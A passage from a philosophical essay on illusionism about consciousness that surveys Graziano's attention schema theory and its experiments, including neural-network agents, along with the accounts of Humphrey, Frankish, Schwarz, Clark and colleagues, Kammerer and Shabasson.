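3. The parts of his brain that handle concepts receive this information along with the visual model, and he comes to believe that there is an apple and that he is aware of it.
4. The parts that handle speech turn the belief into words.

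Bob's statement "I am aware of the apple" is close to the truth, because he is attending to the apple. His mistake is to think that his awareness is an intangible essence. Graziano locates this mistake at step 2, because he thinks the schema depicts attention as an essence, as automatically as the visual system makes the apple look red. But the schema might only leave out the mechanism of attention. In that case, Bob would make the mistake at step 3, by assuming that something with no apparent parts has no parts.

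*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates two inferences in the theory. The first is that an attention schema exists, based on the finding that people control their attention better when they are aware of what they attend to. The second is that the information in the schema is the information behind people's judgements that they are aware. Almost all of the experiments concern only whether a schema exists and is useful.

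### Attention without awareness

People sometimes attend to things without being aware of them. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* reports three experiments in which a cue shown to one eye drew people's attention, even though they had been unable, in an earlier test, to tell which eye was receiving it. Graziano's theory allows for this because the brain's model of its own attention can fail to represent where attention is. The theory also predicts that people will control their attention poorly when they are unaware of what they are attending to.

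Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, tested the prediction. Participants stared at the centre of a screen while a ring flashed in one of ten places. Half a second later a slanted line appeared, either where the ring had been or slightly to one side, and they pressed a key to show which way it slanted. For each person, the line appeared on the same side of the ring 70% of the time. The ring was either red and easy to see, or black and invisible because a pattern of black rings followed it.

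The researchers measured two effects. The ring's pull is how much faster people responded to a line at the ring's position than to a line beside it. The learned shift is how much faster they responded to a line on the more likely side than to one on the other side.

| Participants | What they were aware of | Ring's pull | Learned shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | The ring and the rule about sides | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
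| 25 | The ring only | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
| 27 | Neither | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms (not significant) |
| 36, with 600 trials instead of 200 | Neither | – | No clear effect until the last 100 trials, then 10.7 ms |

An invisible ring still drew attention, but people were slow to learn to shift their attention from it to the more likely side. People who saw the ring learned the rule without noticing it, so not knowing the rule can't be the whole explanation. The theory's explanation is that the brain can't adjust attention relative to the ring if its model has no record that attention is on the ring. Wilterson and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a distraction took up more attention when people were unaware of it, which would be odd if awareness were just a high level of attention.

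The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The 10.4-millisecond shift is statistically significant and the 3.8-millisecond shift is not, but the difference between them could easily be chance, given the variation among participants. The longer experiment is more convincing because 36 people showed no clear shift in 500 trials. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that the late effect comes from a slower kind of learning that doesn't need a model.

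Other researchers have found a less consistent pattern. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* reviews experiments on whether people can control how unseen cues affect their attention, and describes conflicting results and too few studies to explain them. *A Cue from the Unconscious* discusses an older experiment by McCormick in which people had to see a cue to shift their attention away from it. They first had to overcome the cue's pull on their attention, so the experiment left open whether unseen cues could direct attention when there was no pull to resist. The rings also drew attention to themselves, so awareness may help people redirect attention that something has already captured, without being necessary for every kind of control.

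Even if the prediction is right, the experiments provide little evidence about belief in qualia. The researchers asked people whether they had seen a ring, not whether their experience of it seemed physical. A realist can accept every result and attribute the improved control to felt experience.

### Looking for the model in the brain

In 2016 Graziano's group scanned people's brains while they were either aware or unaware of something they saw, and tried to keep the amount of attention equal. Awareness was associated with activity in networks overlapping the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. Morales and colleagues objected that the group had not controlled attention well enough. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano agreed that attention behaves differently when people are aware, but argued that the amount of attention was roughly equal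 and that any imbalance probably didn't explain the result. This problem is especially difficult for the theory's supporters, because they expect attention to behave differently without awareness.

Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, scanned people as they read stories about themselves or someone else attending to an object. Activity in the left temporoparietal junction differed depending on whether the person in the story chose to attend or the object drew their attention. So the brain seems to represent more about attention than where somebody is looking. But the participants were reading about attention, so the scans may show how people understand stories rather than an automatic model that tracks their own attention from moment to moment.

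### Agents with and without a model

Researchers can add an attention schema to an artificial agent, or remove it, and see what changes. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network to catch a ball falling through a grid of 100 squares. Random noise covered the grid except inside a movable three-by-three spotlight, which was the agent's attention. A second grid, the agent's attention schema, showed only where the spotlight was. The agent could earn up to 5 points a game for keeping the spotlight on the ball.

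After 1,500 rounds of training, agents with the second grid, the schema, scored about 3.5 points, while agents trained without it scored about 0.4. Agents trained with the schema did much worse when the researchers switched it off. In principle, an agent could have located the spotlight by finding the patch without noise, so the schema mainly made existing information easier to use.

The researchers supplied this schema, so the experiment shows that a schema is useful but not that a brain would develop one. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke and Doerig (2024) gave a ball-catching agent spare resources to use freely. With training, these resources developed into an attention schema, which helped more when the agent was less certain where its attention was.

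A schema may also help agents deal with one another. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) reported preliminary evidence of this in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, then tested transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots. One network had to distinguish real records of another's attention from scrambled ones, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 53% when neither network had a schema, 55% when only the judging network had one, 71% when only the other network did, and 81% when both did. The main benefit was that a schema made a network's attention easier for other networks to interpret. Pairs of networks that coloured a picture together also received a higher average reward when both had schemas (2.04) than when neither did (1.76).

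However, the schema made no significant difference to how well the networks classified images. Graziano claims that people use their model of attention to understand one another and that they need it to control their own attention. This result fits the first claim better than the second, although telling pictures of golf balls from pictures of garbage trucks may not require much control of attention. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes a transformer with a schema intended to manage its attention more efficiently.

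None of these agents judges that it has an inner life. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which classifies the theory as illusionist, gives the example of asking an AI with an attention schema what it is. The AI might say it feels it has a mind focusing on the user's words, and on this theory it would be truthfully reporting what its schema contains. But the ball-catching agent's schema contains only the position of a square, so if that agent could talk, it would presumably report a position. A chatbot might say much more, but it could have learned to do so from human writing. The agents are good evidence that a simplified model of attention can be useful, but they are not yet evidence that having one leads to belief in qualia.

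### Why Graziano prefers "caricature"

Graziano thinks people hear the word "illusion" and conclude that nothing is there. He compares consciousness to a picture of a house, photocopied so many times that it is a black-and-white blur. It would be silly to search for a blurry, two-dimensional house three inches tall, but also wrong to say there is no house. He calls consciousness a caricature because a caricature distorts something real, and because he thinks the distortion is useful.

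His 2024 paper distinguishes two kinds of illusionism. Hard illusionism holds that people have a model of consciousness that corresponds to nothing, perhaps because their culture taught it to them, while subtle illusionism holds that the model inaccurately represents something real. Graziano prefers the subtle kind because evolution is unlikely to have produced a model of nothing, which would waste energy, and because nearly everyone across cultures seems to have the same model. The surveys by Sytsma, Díaz and others weaken the second reason, though people might share a model of awareness without sharing philosophers' views about it.

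Frankish's strong illusionism differs from hard illusionism in accepting that introspection responds to real, quasi-phenomenal properties of the brain. Graziano says that attention is real but the intangible essence is not, so his own theory is subtle illusionism in his terms and close to strong illusionism in Frankish's.

Graziano also argues that realists can't avoid subtle illusionism. Even if a real feeling arose in Bob's brain, neurons would have to detect it before he could mention it, and his words would depend on a simplified model of the feeling, because all of the brain's models simplify. This is a good reason to doubt that people describe their experience perfectly. But a map of New York is also a simplification, and the city really has the streets it shows. The general rule that models are inaccurate is therefore not enough to show that felt quality is one of the inaccurate parts.

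The same paper sketches illusionist versions of two other theories, in which the brain models either how integrated its information is or the "global workspace" that broadcasts selected information to many of its systems. Graziano suspects that attention, integration and the workspace are aspects of one process. If so, his basic idea could still be right even if the brain models something other than attention.

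### What missing detail can explain

This may explain why people don't know how their awareness works, but not why they think it has a felt quality. Balog imagines yogis who detect their own brain states without knowing what the states are, and who admit their ignorance. The brain's model of the arm also contains nothing about bones or blood vessels, but people don't conclude when they close their eyes that they have a ghostly arm.

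Graziano's partial answer is that people can look at their arms but not at their attention, so nothing corrects the simple description of it. The description also doesn't indicate that it is incomplete. Someone who took it to be complete would conclude that awareness has no parts or mechanism, and might well call it non-physical. This is plausible, and because the same schema accompanies every experience, it would explain why the mistake is systematic. But it still doesn't explain why people treat the description as complete, so some illusionists add built-in assumptions about how people know their own minds.

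Graziano has a harder time explaining the felt quality itself. People can attend to thoughts as well as to pains, so the schema should represent both as vividly present to a mind. Yet hardly anyone is puzzled by how a brain could believe that Canberra is in Australia. Graziano could attribute the special character of pain or redness to the sensory models, which compress complicated information into something simple, but a simple representation need not represent a feeling. He does say that the schema depicts an essence, which would fill this gap, but it isn't clear why a model for controlling attention would need to depict one. The ball-catching agent controlled its attention well with a model that left out the mechanism and put nothing in its place.

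### Humphrey's loops

Humphrey offers a reason for the brain to exaggerate. He compares the brain state that looks magical from inside to Gregory's model of the impossible triangle, and calls it an "ipsundrum". Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, explains how Humphrey thinks it evolved. Animals first responded to stimulation according to whether it was good or bad for them. These responses later became internal and formed feedback loops between the brain's sensory and motor areas. Activity in these loops stretches each sensation into a "thick moment", and a creature that monitors this activity gets the impression of phenomenal properties.

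Humphrey thinks evolution favoured the impression because creatures that are amazed by their own experience enjoy being alive and want to go on living. One of his examples is H.D., a woman blind from childhood who had eye surgery in her twenties. Afterwards she could recognise objects and was learning to find her way around by sight, but she insisted she was still blind and became depressed. Humphrey thinks she could perceive things but had no visual sensations, and so lacked what matters most about seeing. As Marcinčinová notes, he has since dropped the ipsundrum comparison and distanced himself from illusionism. He doesn't think the brain is making a mistake, so he now calls phenomenal properties an invention and his view "phenomenal surrealism".

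Humphrey's account handles the objection from missing detail better than Graziano's, because Humphrey says what the brain adds. Sensations represent how a stimulus matters to the creature, and an impressive representation could make the creature value its life more. But a creature could want to live without believing that it has non-physical qualities, and it isn't obvious why a feedback loop would seem magical rather than prolonged. H.D.'s case doesn't decide between Humphrey and the realists. A realist would say that she lacked real visual qualities, and she may have been depressed simply because she had hoped to see better.

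### Frankish's model of reactions

Frankish has more recently proposed that introspection represents people's reactions to what they perceive, such as the distress a toothache causes. The brain keeps a much simplified model of these reactions, the reactivity schema, and people's judgements about their pain draw on it. In a talk that Clark quotes, Frankish says that this makes an experience seem to be "an essence of significance, a pure feel". He adds that there is really no feel, only the reactions.

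Of the three accounts, this one gives the most promising answer to the objection. A toothache and the sight of a red postbox provoke different reactions, so a model of reactions could represent the two experiences as feeling different. The belief about Canberra provokes almost no reaction, which may be why nobody finds it puzzling. The model also represents how much an experience matters to the person, which is a large part of what people mean when they say pain feels awful. However, Frankish's proposal has no experimental programme like the one Graziano has built around attention.

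Clark thinks the reactivity schema may explain how real qualities arise. If introspection gives people something that has no apparent structure and seems like a quality, Clark sees no reason to call it an illusion. He thinks people would be wrong only if they judged it to be non-physical. Clark is right that a simplified model needn't be false. But he takes the content of the model to be a quality present in experience, whereas Frankish thinks the brain only represents such a quality.

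Frankish still has to explain why the schema represents a feel at all. If the schema only left out the structure of the reactions, people might judge, like the yogis, that they were in some important state they knew little about. For them to judge that they have "a pure feel", the brain must also represent the significance of the reactions as a simple property of the experience. Frankish needs to show how it does this without presupposing a felt quality.

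## A perceiver that treats its inputs as certain

Frankish's view requires the brain to represent a simple quality without containing one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks a brain might do something like this just because of how it learns from its senses.

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) looks out of his window and sees water running down the street. He can't tell by looking that it isn't vodka, and the rain might be staged for a film. What he sees should change his beliefs about the weather, but it doesn't make any ordinary statement about the weather certain.

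Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, someone who learns for certain that a statement E is true should give any other statement A the probability they previously gave it on the assumption of E, written P(A given E). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey explains in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that this is right only if they now fully believe E and E is as relevant to everything else as it was before. A glimpse through a window seems to supply no statement that meets both conditions.

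In 1965 Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Take a set of possibilities that the glimpse bears on directly, exactly one of which must be true, and call each of them an E. Then:

new P(A) = the sum, over every E, of P(A given E) × new P(E)

In his best-known example, a shopkeeper thinks a cloth has a 0.3 chance of being green, 0.3 of being blue and 0.4 of being violet. A glimpse by candlelight changes these to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The chance of selling the cloth tomorrow is 0.4 if it is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet. Before the glimpse, the overall chance of a sale was (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.56. Afterwards it is (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.8) = 0.42. The shopkeeper now has less hope of a sale, but isn't certain of anything about the cloth.

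### Where the new figures come from

Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why the glimpse should lead to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 rather than other figures. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. The glimpse alone can't determine the figures, because a shopkeeper who knew that nearly all the stock was violet should arrive at different ones.

Adding the shopkeeper's earlier beliefs about the cloth isn't enough either. If the shopkeeper looks again from the same spot, the second glimpse should change very little, because it only repeats the first. But a colleague who reached the same three figures by reading a smudged label, and now sees the cloth for the first time, should learn something from the glimpse. Both have the same beliefs about the colour and the same glimpse, so something else must explain why they should respond differently.

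Schwarz's solution, borrowed from artificial intelligence, is to give the perceiver an extra proposition that becomes certain whenever a particular sensory signal arrives. He calls such propositions "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers, but "sensor proposition" is clearer. Let S be the sensor proposition for the candlelit glimpse. The shopkeeper's brain needs a prior expectation of how likely S is for each colour. The third column below lists these expectations, using figures invented for the example.

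| Colour | Before | Chance of S given this colour | Before × chance of S | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.042 | 0.70 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Violet | 0.4 | 0.0075 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.06, the overall chance of S before the glimpse. Dividing each entry by 0.06 gives the final column. This is ordinary updating on something certain, and it produces the same figures that were inputs to Jeffrey's rule. The chance of a sale also falls to 0.42, provided that S is relevant to the sale only through the colour. If S were also evidence of a stain, for example, the shopkeeper would have to consider more possibilities than the three colours.

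The sensor proposition also explains why a second look adds little. Once the shopkeeper's brain has registered S, it expects S again from the same spot, whatever colour the cloth is, so a second S hardly changes the probabilities. Treating the second glimpse as fresh evidence would instead raise the probability of green from 70% to about 88%. The colleague's brain has not registered S before, so it does learn something.

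### Certain, and separate from physics

Schwarz imagines building a robot to find mushrooms. Its visual sensor produces the same signal for a red cube in white light as for a white cube in red light, so the robot has to work out which is more likely. The signals are electrical events, but the robot doesn't need beliefs about electricity. Its sensor propositions could be bare tags, such as "A", "B" and "C". An engineer could even install light receptors that produce different signals and connect them to the same tags without changing the robot's beliefs.

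Now suppose the robot learns physics and studies its own circuits. Whenever tag A arrives, the robot is certain of A, though it may be unsure about every mushroom in front of it. No description of its circuits logically implies A, because nobody defined the tag in physical terms. The robot could therefore accept a complete physical account of itself and coherently add "but not A". In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019), Schwarz argues that such a system would be inclined to believe in special facts that perception reveals directly and physics leaves out, even if it lived in a completely physical world.

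People seem to be in a similar position. If you are sitting and reading, you can rule out that you are on an ordinary skiing trip, with icy wind in your face. If experiences are brain states, this seems to mean that you can tell which brain state you are in just by being in it, but the philosopher David Lewis remarked that discoveries in neurophysiology are "not so easy". Schwarz answers that reading and skiing come with incompatible tags. You can rule out skiing because you are certain of the reading tag, without knowing anything about your neurons.

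The account also applies to Mary, the scientist who has never seen red. She knows which brain state red things cause, but she can't work out from this which tag goes with it. If somebody shows her an unlabelled red chip, she becomes certain of a new tag but still can't tell which brain state she is in. Zombies seem conceivable for the same reason, since people can suppose that all the physical facts hold and that there is no tag.

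### Which marks of qualia this explains

The account explains direct apprehension better than it explains the other features traditionally attributed to qualia. The brain becomes certain of the tag without any inference, because the tag is what it reasons from. The account also explains why qualia seem intrinsic, at least in the sense of being independent of any physical or functional description. To explain privacy, it also has to consider how a robot would think about other robots. A robot that met similar robots would naturally suppose that they had tags like its own, but it couldn't tell which ones by inspecting their circuits.

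A bare tag would be ineffable because it has no parts to describe. But people can partly describe colours, for example by saying that orange looks more like red than like green. Schwarz allows for this by suggesting that the brain first sorts raw signals into colours, edges and sounds, so that each tag marks a place in an organised space. The account then fits Dennett's claim that experiences are hard but not impossible to describe.

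Sensor propositions also help explain why colours and pains puzzle people more than beliefs do, which was a difficulty for the attention schema. The belief that Canberra is in Australia isn't a sensory input, so it needs no tag. Schwarz also gives a reason to expect "immediate knowledge" and "primitive quality attribution". Chalmers lists both among the likely parts of a solution in his reply to commentators on the meta-problem, according to Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*.

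The account does less well at explaining why pain is awful. The robot could have one tag for damage and another for a red flower, and be equally certain of both. Schwarz does discuss the related puzzle of why the feeling of burning your fingers seems to suit burnt fingers. A world in which people had that feeling when they looked at flowers seems conceivable but very strange. He explains that perception can work only if the brain starts with strong expectations about what causes each tag, so it treats such a swap as extremely improbable. But these expectations don't explain why burning hurts, since a smoke alarm is also strong evidence of burning and hearing one isn't agony. Frankish's idea that people represent their own reactions might fill this gap, and Schwarz's account doesn't rule it out.

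It is also unclear why the robot would take its tags to be about its own experience, rather than treat A as an extra property of the mushroom. Schwarz thinks brains do reuse sensory features to represent outside objects, which would explain why redness seems to be on the surface of a tomato. To judge that an *experience* has a special quality, a perceiver also needs some idea of itself as having experiences, and sensor propositions don't supply that.

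The certainty applies to the tag, not to any description of it. Schwarz can therefore accept that jacktlab didn't know whether to call the card at the edge of vision red or black, and that Chase can't tell whether his coffee has changed. A bare tag can't be false because it makes no claim about the world, but the statement "My experience is not a functional state" does make a claim, so it could be false.

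### Confident guesses in the middle

Andy Clark (not the Tom Clark who defends felt qualities against Frankish), Friston and Wilkinson give a similar account in *Bayesing Qualia* (2019). They describe the brain as a hierarchy that infers the causes of its sensory signals. In their account, redness and pain are inferences in the middle of the hierarchy, above the raw signals and below representations of whole situations.

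On this account, evolution made some mid-level inferences especially confident. Fernando and colleagues repeat the example of an animal that sees a predator's red beak and does better to flee than to question whether the beak is red. Higher-level inferences remain more flexible, since what looks like a water fountain might be a vodka fountain or part of a dream. Advanced creatures learn to hold fixed how a thing looks while they try out different explanations for that appearance. They then begin to think of the appearance as separate from the world, and become increasingly puzzled by it.

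Clark and colleagues trace the certainty to its survival value, while Schwarz traces it to the role of an input in learning. Clark and colleagues' mid-level inferences, such as that a beak is red, can also be false, but Schwarz's sensor propositions can't. The accounts are otherwise close, because Schwarz's tags also come after the brain has processed the raw signals.

Confidence can't be the whole explanation of the puzzlement. People are extremely confident that they have hands, and hardly anyone thinks that physics leaves hands out. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) proposes instead that some of the brain's inferences, including "experience arising" and the "self", appear to the system as things that objectively exist. Schwarz's answer is that tags are logically independent of physical facts as well as certain. Clark and colleagues get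 some of this independence from the fact that one look can have many causes. That shows that the look doesn't settle what is in the world, but not why a full description of the brain would seem to leave the look out.

Fernando and colleagues object that the account ignores the social origin of talk about qualia. They say that even the word "red" depends on a shared convention, and that languages divide up the colours differently. Schwarz, by contrast, thinks a being without language could be puzzled about consciousness. He may be right that something seems odd before anyone has words for it, but it is hard to imagine the hard problem itself occurring to a creature that couldn't ask a question.

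### Unreal, or real and bound to puzzle us

In passages quoted on The Philosophy Forum, Clark and colleagues say that qualia are an illusion if the word means raw data. But they also say their view is a way of being "a revisionary kind of qualia realist", because the brain infers qualia much as it infers dogs and cats. Two forum members, Isaac and Michael, drew opposite conclusions. Michael asked whether the theory would also imply that dogs and cats don't exist. Isaac pointed out that researchers have linked out-of-body experiences to activity in particular brain areas without showing that anybody leaves their body.

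Both comparisons are fair. Brains infer things that exist and things that don't, so calling qualia inferences doesn't settle whether they are real.

Schwarz says the appearance of non-physical properties is an illusion, but he doesn't conclude that nobody feels pain. He imagines physical beings who utter a sentence whenever they burn their fingers and the matching tag arrives. If pressed, he would call the sentence true, because the rules of their language make it the right thing to say. In a stricter sense, he thinks it is neither true nor false, because it doesn't represent the world as any particular way. In a blog post, also called *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, he describes himself as "in a sense" an illusionist about phenomenal properties. But he adds that people shouldn't give every sensor proposition a probability of zero, because they then couldn't learn from their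 senses.

A reader of the post asked Schwarz why he didn't choose a more realist view. "There is a chair here" isn't equivalent to any statement about the materials chairs are made of, yet physical facts can make it true, and the same might go for "I am in pain". Schwarz seems to have some sympathy with this idea. In 2019, he told a different reader, on his blog post about *Imaginary Foundations*, that sensor propositions might be "primitive modes of presentations" of experiences, meaning basic ways of thinking about them. A tag would then pick out a real brain event, much as "the morning star" picks out Venus. People's only mistake would be to think that the event wasn't physical, and many physicalist realists already believe that people make this mistake.

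Haze (2023), in *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument*, develops the less realist reading. Dualists argue that if zombies are possible, God had more to do after creating the physical world, so physicalism is false. Haze accepts that zombies are possible but denies that this means God had more to do. If "I am seeing this" doesn't describe the world, then adding it or its denial to a complete physical description leaves us describing the same world. A dualist can insist that the sentence does describe the world, but Haze replies that people are certain only of the tag, and so don't need to believe the descriptive version.

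This is an ingenious way to defend physicalism, but it makes ordinary talk about pain look odd. When a nurse says that a patient is in pain, the nurse seems to be making a claim about the patient that could be wrong. Haze could say that the nurse means pain in the functional sense. But then "pain" must mean something else when the patient says "I am in pain", even though the patient seems to be confirming exactly what the nurse said.

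So neither account shows that qualia are unreal. But if either is correct, a purely functional mind would be quite likely to judge itself non-functional, so that judgement is weaker evidence for realism than it seems. Schwarz's account also threatens the appeal to acquaintance. On his account the certainty is real, but it attaches to something that isn't a claim about anything, so it can't support the claim that experience has a non-functional nature. A realist could answer that acquaintance with a felt quality makes the tag certain, but the robot's tags become certain without it.

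### Whether brains work this way

Schwarz presents his model as an ideal that real brains could only approximate. An eye with 1,000 × 1,000 receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, could produce 10 to the power of a million different patterns, and no brain could store a separate expectation for each. He suggests that the senses first produce a single best guess about the scene, which is the input to the rest of the mind. This would let someone duck before working out whether the object flying at them was really a rock. It would also explain why the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to people who know they are equal, since the process that makes the guess can't use that knowledge.

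Experience also seems to depend on a later stage than the raw signals, since people who see a different picture with each eye usually experience the two alternately. Schwarz thinks consciousness may be involved in something like the two-stage process, but he calls this "mere speculation".

Similar models are standard in artificial intelligence and have been useful in the neuroscience of perception. That is some evidence that brains learn in roughly this way, but weaker evidence about the source of the hard problem. By Schwarz's definition, a brain has sensor propositions if some state in it does approximately the right job in learning. A brain could meet that definition even if the state were unavailable to thought and speech, as the pattern of its blood flow is. To explain why people talk about qualia, Schwarz needs the tags to be available to the parts of the brain responsible for reasoning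 and speech, and models of perceptual learning don't show that they are.

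## Two theories of why the illusion is hard to doubt

Schwarz's robot is certain of its tags, but certainty alone doesn't explain why so many people find illusionism absurd. People are also certain that they have hands, yet they can imagine being wrong about that. Most people can't imagine being wrong about having experiences, and Kammerer thinks illusionists have to explain why.

### Imagining a mistake

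Someone who measures the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure readily accepts that they are the same length, even though they still look unequal. Kammerer compares this with a much firmer belief, that he has two hands. Sight, memory and other people's testimony all support it, and it would take extraordinary evidence to change his mind. But he can easily describe how it might be false. He could be an armless man dreaming, or a brain in a vat.

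He then looks at a friend's red dress and tries to suppose that he only seems to be having a visual experience of it, but he can't. The way things seem to him already appears to be the experience. He believes very firmly in both his hands and the experience, but he has no clear idea of what it would be to be wrong about the experience. The illusion meta-problem, which Chalmers calls the "resistance problem", is to explain this difference. The same difficulty probably gives the no-gap objection much of its appeal.

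People accept that they can make some mistakes about experience. Kammerer separates false judgements from false appearances. Someone who expects a yellow table may carelessly judge a white table to be yellow, although it looks white to them. In odd lighting, the table might actually look yellow. The blindfolded freshman who screamed at an icicle could easily have made a careless judgement that he was in pain. But suppose that for a second everything appeared to him exactly as if he were in pain, so that he would have made the same judgement however carefully he attended. Most people would then say that he really was in pain for that second. Illusionism requires false appearances, so people can accept that they sometimes misname a colour or forget a taste and still find illusionism impossible to imagine.

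It isn't clear how many people share the difficulty. Díaz asked people whether pain is just brain activity, but someone can agree that it is without thinking that pain only seems to have a felt quality. The difficulty is common among philosophers, at least, some of whom have called illusionism "crazy", "absurd" and "obviously false" in print.

### White light and a golden detector

Graziano compares resistance to his theory with the resistance Newton met when he claimed that white light was a mixture of colours. The visual system represents white as simple, so people thought white light was pure and found Newton's claim hard to accept. Kammerer replies that they could at least understand the claim, because it meant that white light wasn't the way it looked.

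An anonymous reviewer suggested strengthening Graziano's explanation with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's idea that sometimes nobody can say how a statement could be false until somebody invents an alternative. In the eighteenth century, nobody could say how space might fail to obey Euclid's geometry, and perhaps people today are in the same position with consciousness. But Kant suggested at the time that Euclidean space might belong only to how things appear to us, not to things in themselves. People could therefore consider that reality might differ from appearance without having another geometry, whereas they struggle to form the same thought about experience.

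Pereboom argues that the illusion is hard to doubt because people can check their eyesight but not their introspection. Kammerer tests this by imagining that physicists predict a new particle that they can detect only with an instrument that takes all the gold on Earth to build. They can build only one, so they can't independently check its readings, yet they could easily suppose that it was faulty. The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that physicists know how detectors go wrong, whereas nobody knows how introspection works. So Kammerer imagines that aliens leave a detector on Earth for something that human physics doesn't cover. Nobody knows how it works or what it detects, but the scientists who rely on it could still wonder whether it was broken.

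The examples show that the lack of a check isn't enough to make error unimaginable. They suggest that it also matters whether people can tell a reading from the thing it is supposed to detect. The scientists can do this with their detector, but someone who introspects a pain seems to find only the pain. An illusionist has to explain why people can't separate the reading from the pain.

### Julie and the red rose

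Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, traces the difficulty of doubting the illusion to how people ordinarily understand perception. He thinks people introspect using the same naive theory of the mind that they use to work out what others see and feel. This theory is innate and automatic, and people can't simply decide to revise it. When someone thinks of an experience of red, their brain combines the concept of red that they also apply to surfaces with a general concept of experience, which gets its meaning from the naive theory.

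Nobody consciously recites the naive theory, but Kammerer sums up its core in four principles:

1. Things can appear to a person, and the appearance may be correct or incorrect.
2. Things appear to a person because something affects the person inwardly, without their doing anything. This inner state is an experience.
3. What appears to the person is whatever the inner state resembles more closely than any other state they could be in.
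4. An experience of something is an inner state that makes that thing appear.

Suppose Julie hallucinates a red rose. The naive theory easily explains this. Julie is in the state that most resembles the presence of a red rose, so a red rose appears to her even though there is no rose. People thus understand perceptual error as having a misleading experience.

Now suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose. By the third principle, she must be in whichever state most resembles an experience of a red rose. The state that most resembles it is an experience of a red rose, so she is having one and the appearance is true. Anyone who tries to imagine that the appearance is false is trying to imagine a contradiction.

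Conversely, if Julie has the experience, she is in a state that perfectly resembles it, so the experience appears to her. The naive theory therefore implies that people can't be wrong about their experiences and can't miss them, two claims that philosophers associate with Descartes. It would also explain why people who try to introspect the *appearance* of an experience find only the experience, since according to the theory the same features make a state an experience and make that experience appear to the person.

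Kammerer thinks the naive theory is badly wrong, because nothing in the brain makes things appear by resembling them. He compares it with naive physics, in which moving objects carry an inner "impetus" and vacuum cleaners exert a special sucking force. Illusionists can avoid the contradiction by using something close to the judgement sense of "seems", in which experiences can seem to exist without existing. Kammerer also offers an explanation of why people keep returning to the other sense.

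The third principle is the most doubtful. A photograph of a rose resembles itself more closely than anything else does, but nobody takes it to be a photograph of itself. People might similarly assume that an experience resembles a rose without assuming that the experience also makes itself appear. Kammerer could answer that the naive theory is cruder than people's ideas about photographs, but then someone has to find out what the theory contains. He points out that philosophers since Aristotle and Epicurus have explained perception by resemblance. That history makes the principle plausible as a natural way of thinking, but it doesn't show that every human brain relies on it. Kammerer claims only to explain how the resistance *could* arise, and he limits his explanation to perceptual experience.

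Kammerer has kept to the same general approach since. Oxford University Press announced his open-access book *House of Mirrors* for October 2026. According to the publisher's description, it argues for illusionism and uses a framework called Meta-Cartesianism to explain why the illusion is unique. The name would suit his 2019 theory, which holds that Descartes was wrong about the mind but right about how people naturally think of it. In recent statements collected in Closer to Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*, he says that the most popular defences of physicalism "simply do not work", and that a good theory of introspection can explain why illusionism looks incoherent.

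### From a tomato to a red feel

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, starts from people's need for reasons. The theory rests on three hypotheses:

- **Introspective opacity:** people can't introspect the brain process that classifies their sensory states. They have access only to the result.
- **The infallibility intuition:** people feel that they can't be wrong about how things seem to them.
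- **The justification constraint:** anyone who judges that something is so believes, at least tacitly, that they have a reason to. It would be absurd to say "The tomato is ripe, but I have no reason to believe it."

Shabasson suggests that the infallibility intuition arises because we have no way to check our judgements about how things seem. If a tomato looks red and then, on a second look, orange, you may conclude that you were wrong about its colour, but you wouldn't conclude that it hadn't looked red the first time. The second look checks only your judgement about the tomato, and people have no inclination to check their judgement about how it seemed in some other way. Evolution may have had little reason to provide such a check, since the classifying process is probably reliable and any checking system could itself go wrong.

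Suppose that a woman looks at a ripe tomato. On Shabasson's theory, the following happens:

1. The tomato causes the visual state that red things normally cause in her.
2. A brain process identifies this state from its neural properties, and she becomes disposed to say that she is having a red feel.
3. She takes this judgement to be infallible, and so to be true.
4. She assumes that something justifies it. This can't be the neural properties, as far as she is concerned, because she has no access to them.
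5. She infers, without noticing, that some other property is present and justifies the judgement. This property is the supposed red feel.

At this point the red feel is only an unspecified property that makes her judgement correct. Shabasson argues that to give it a character of its own, she must take it to be different from a green feel. If a single property supported "red" and "green" equally well, her choice of "red" would be arbitrary. She also takes each feel to be simple, so she can't tell them apart by comparing their parts. She can believe she has told them apart only if she believes she has grasped the whole of each. Because she isn't aware of this reasoning, it seems to her that she knows the red feel directly.

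If Shabasson is right, the brain never represents what a red feel is like, only that there is such a feel, that it differs from others, and that certain objects cause it. People who contemplate a red feel are "contemplating nothing whatsoever". They can still tell it from a green feel, because the underlying brain states differ and lead to different judgements. Frankish's reactivity schema left open the problem of how a brain could represent a simple quality without containing one, and Shabasson's theory would solve it.

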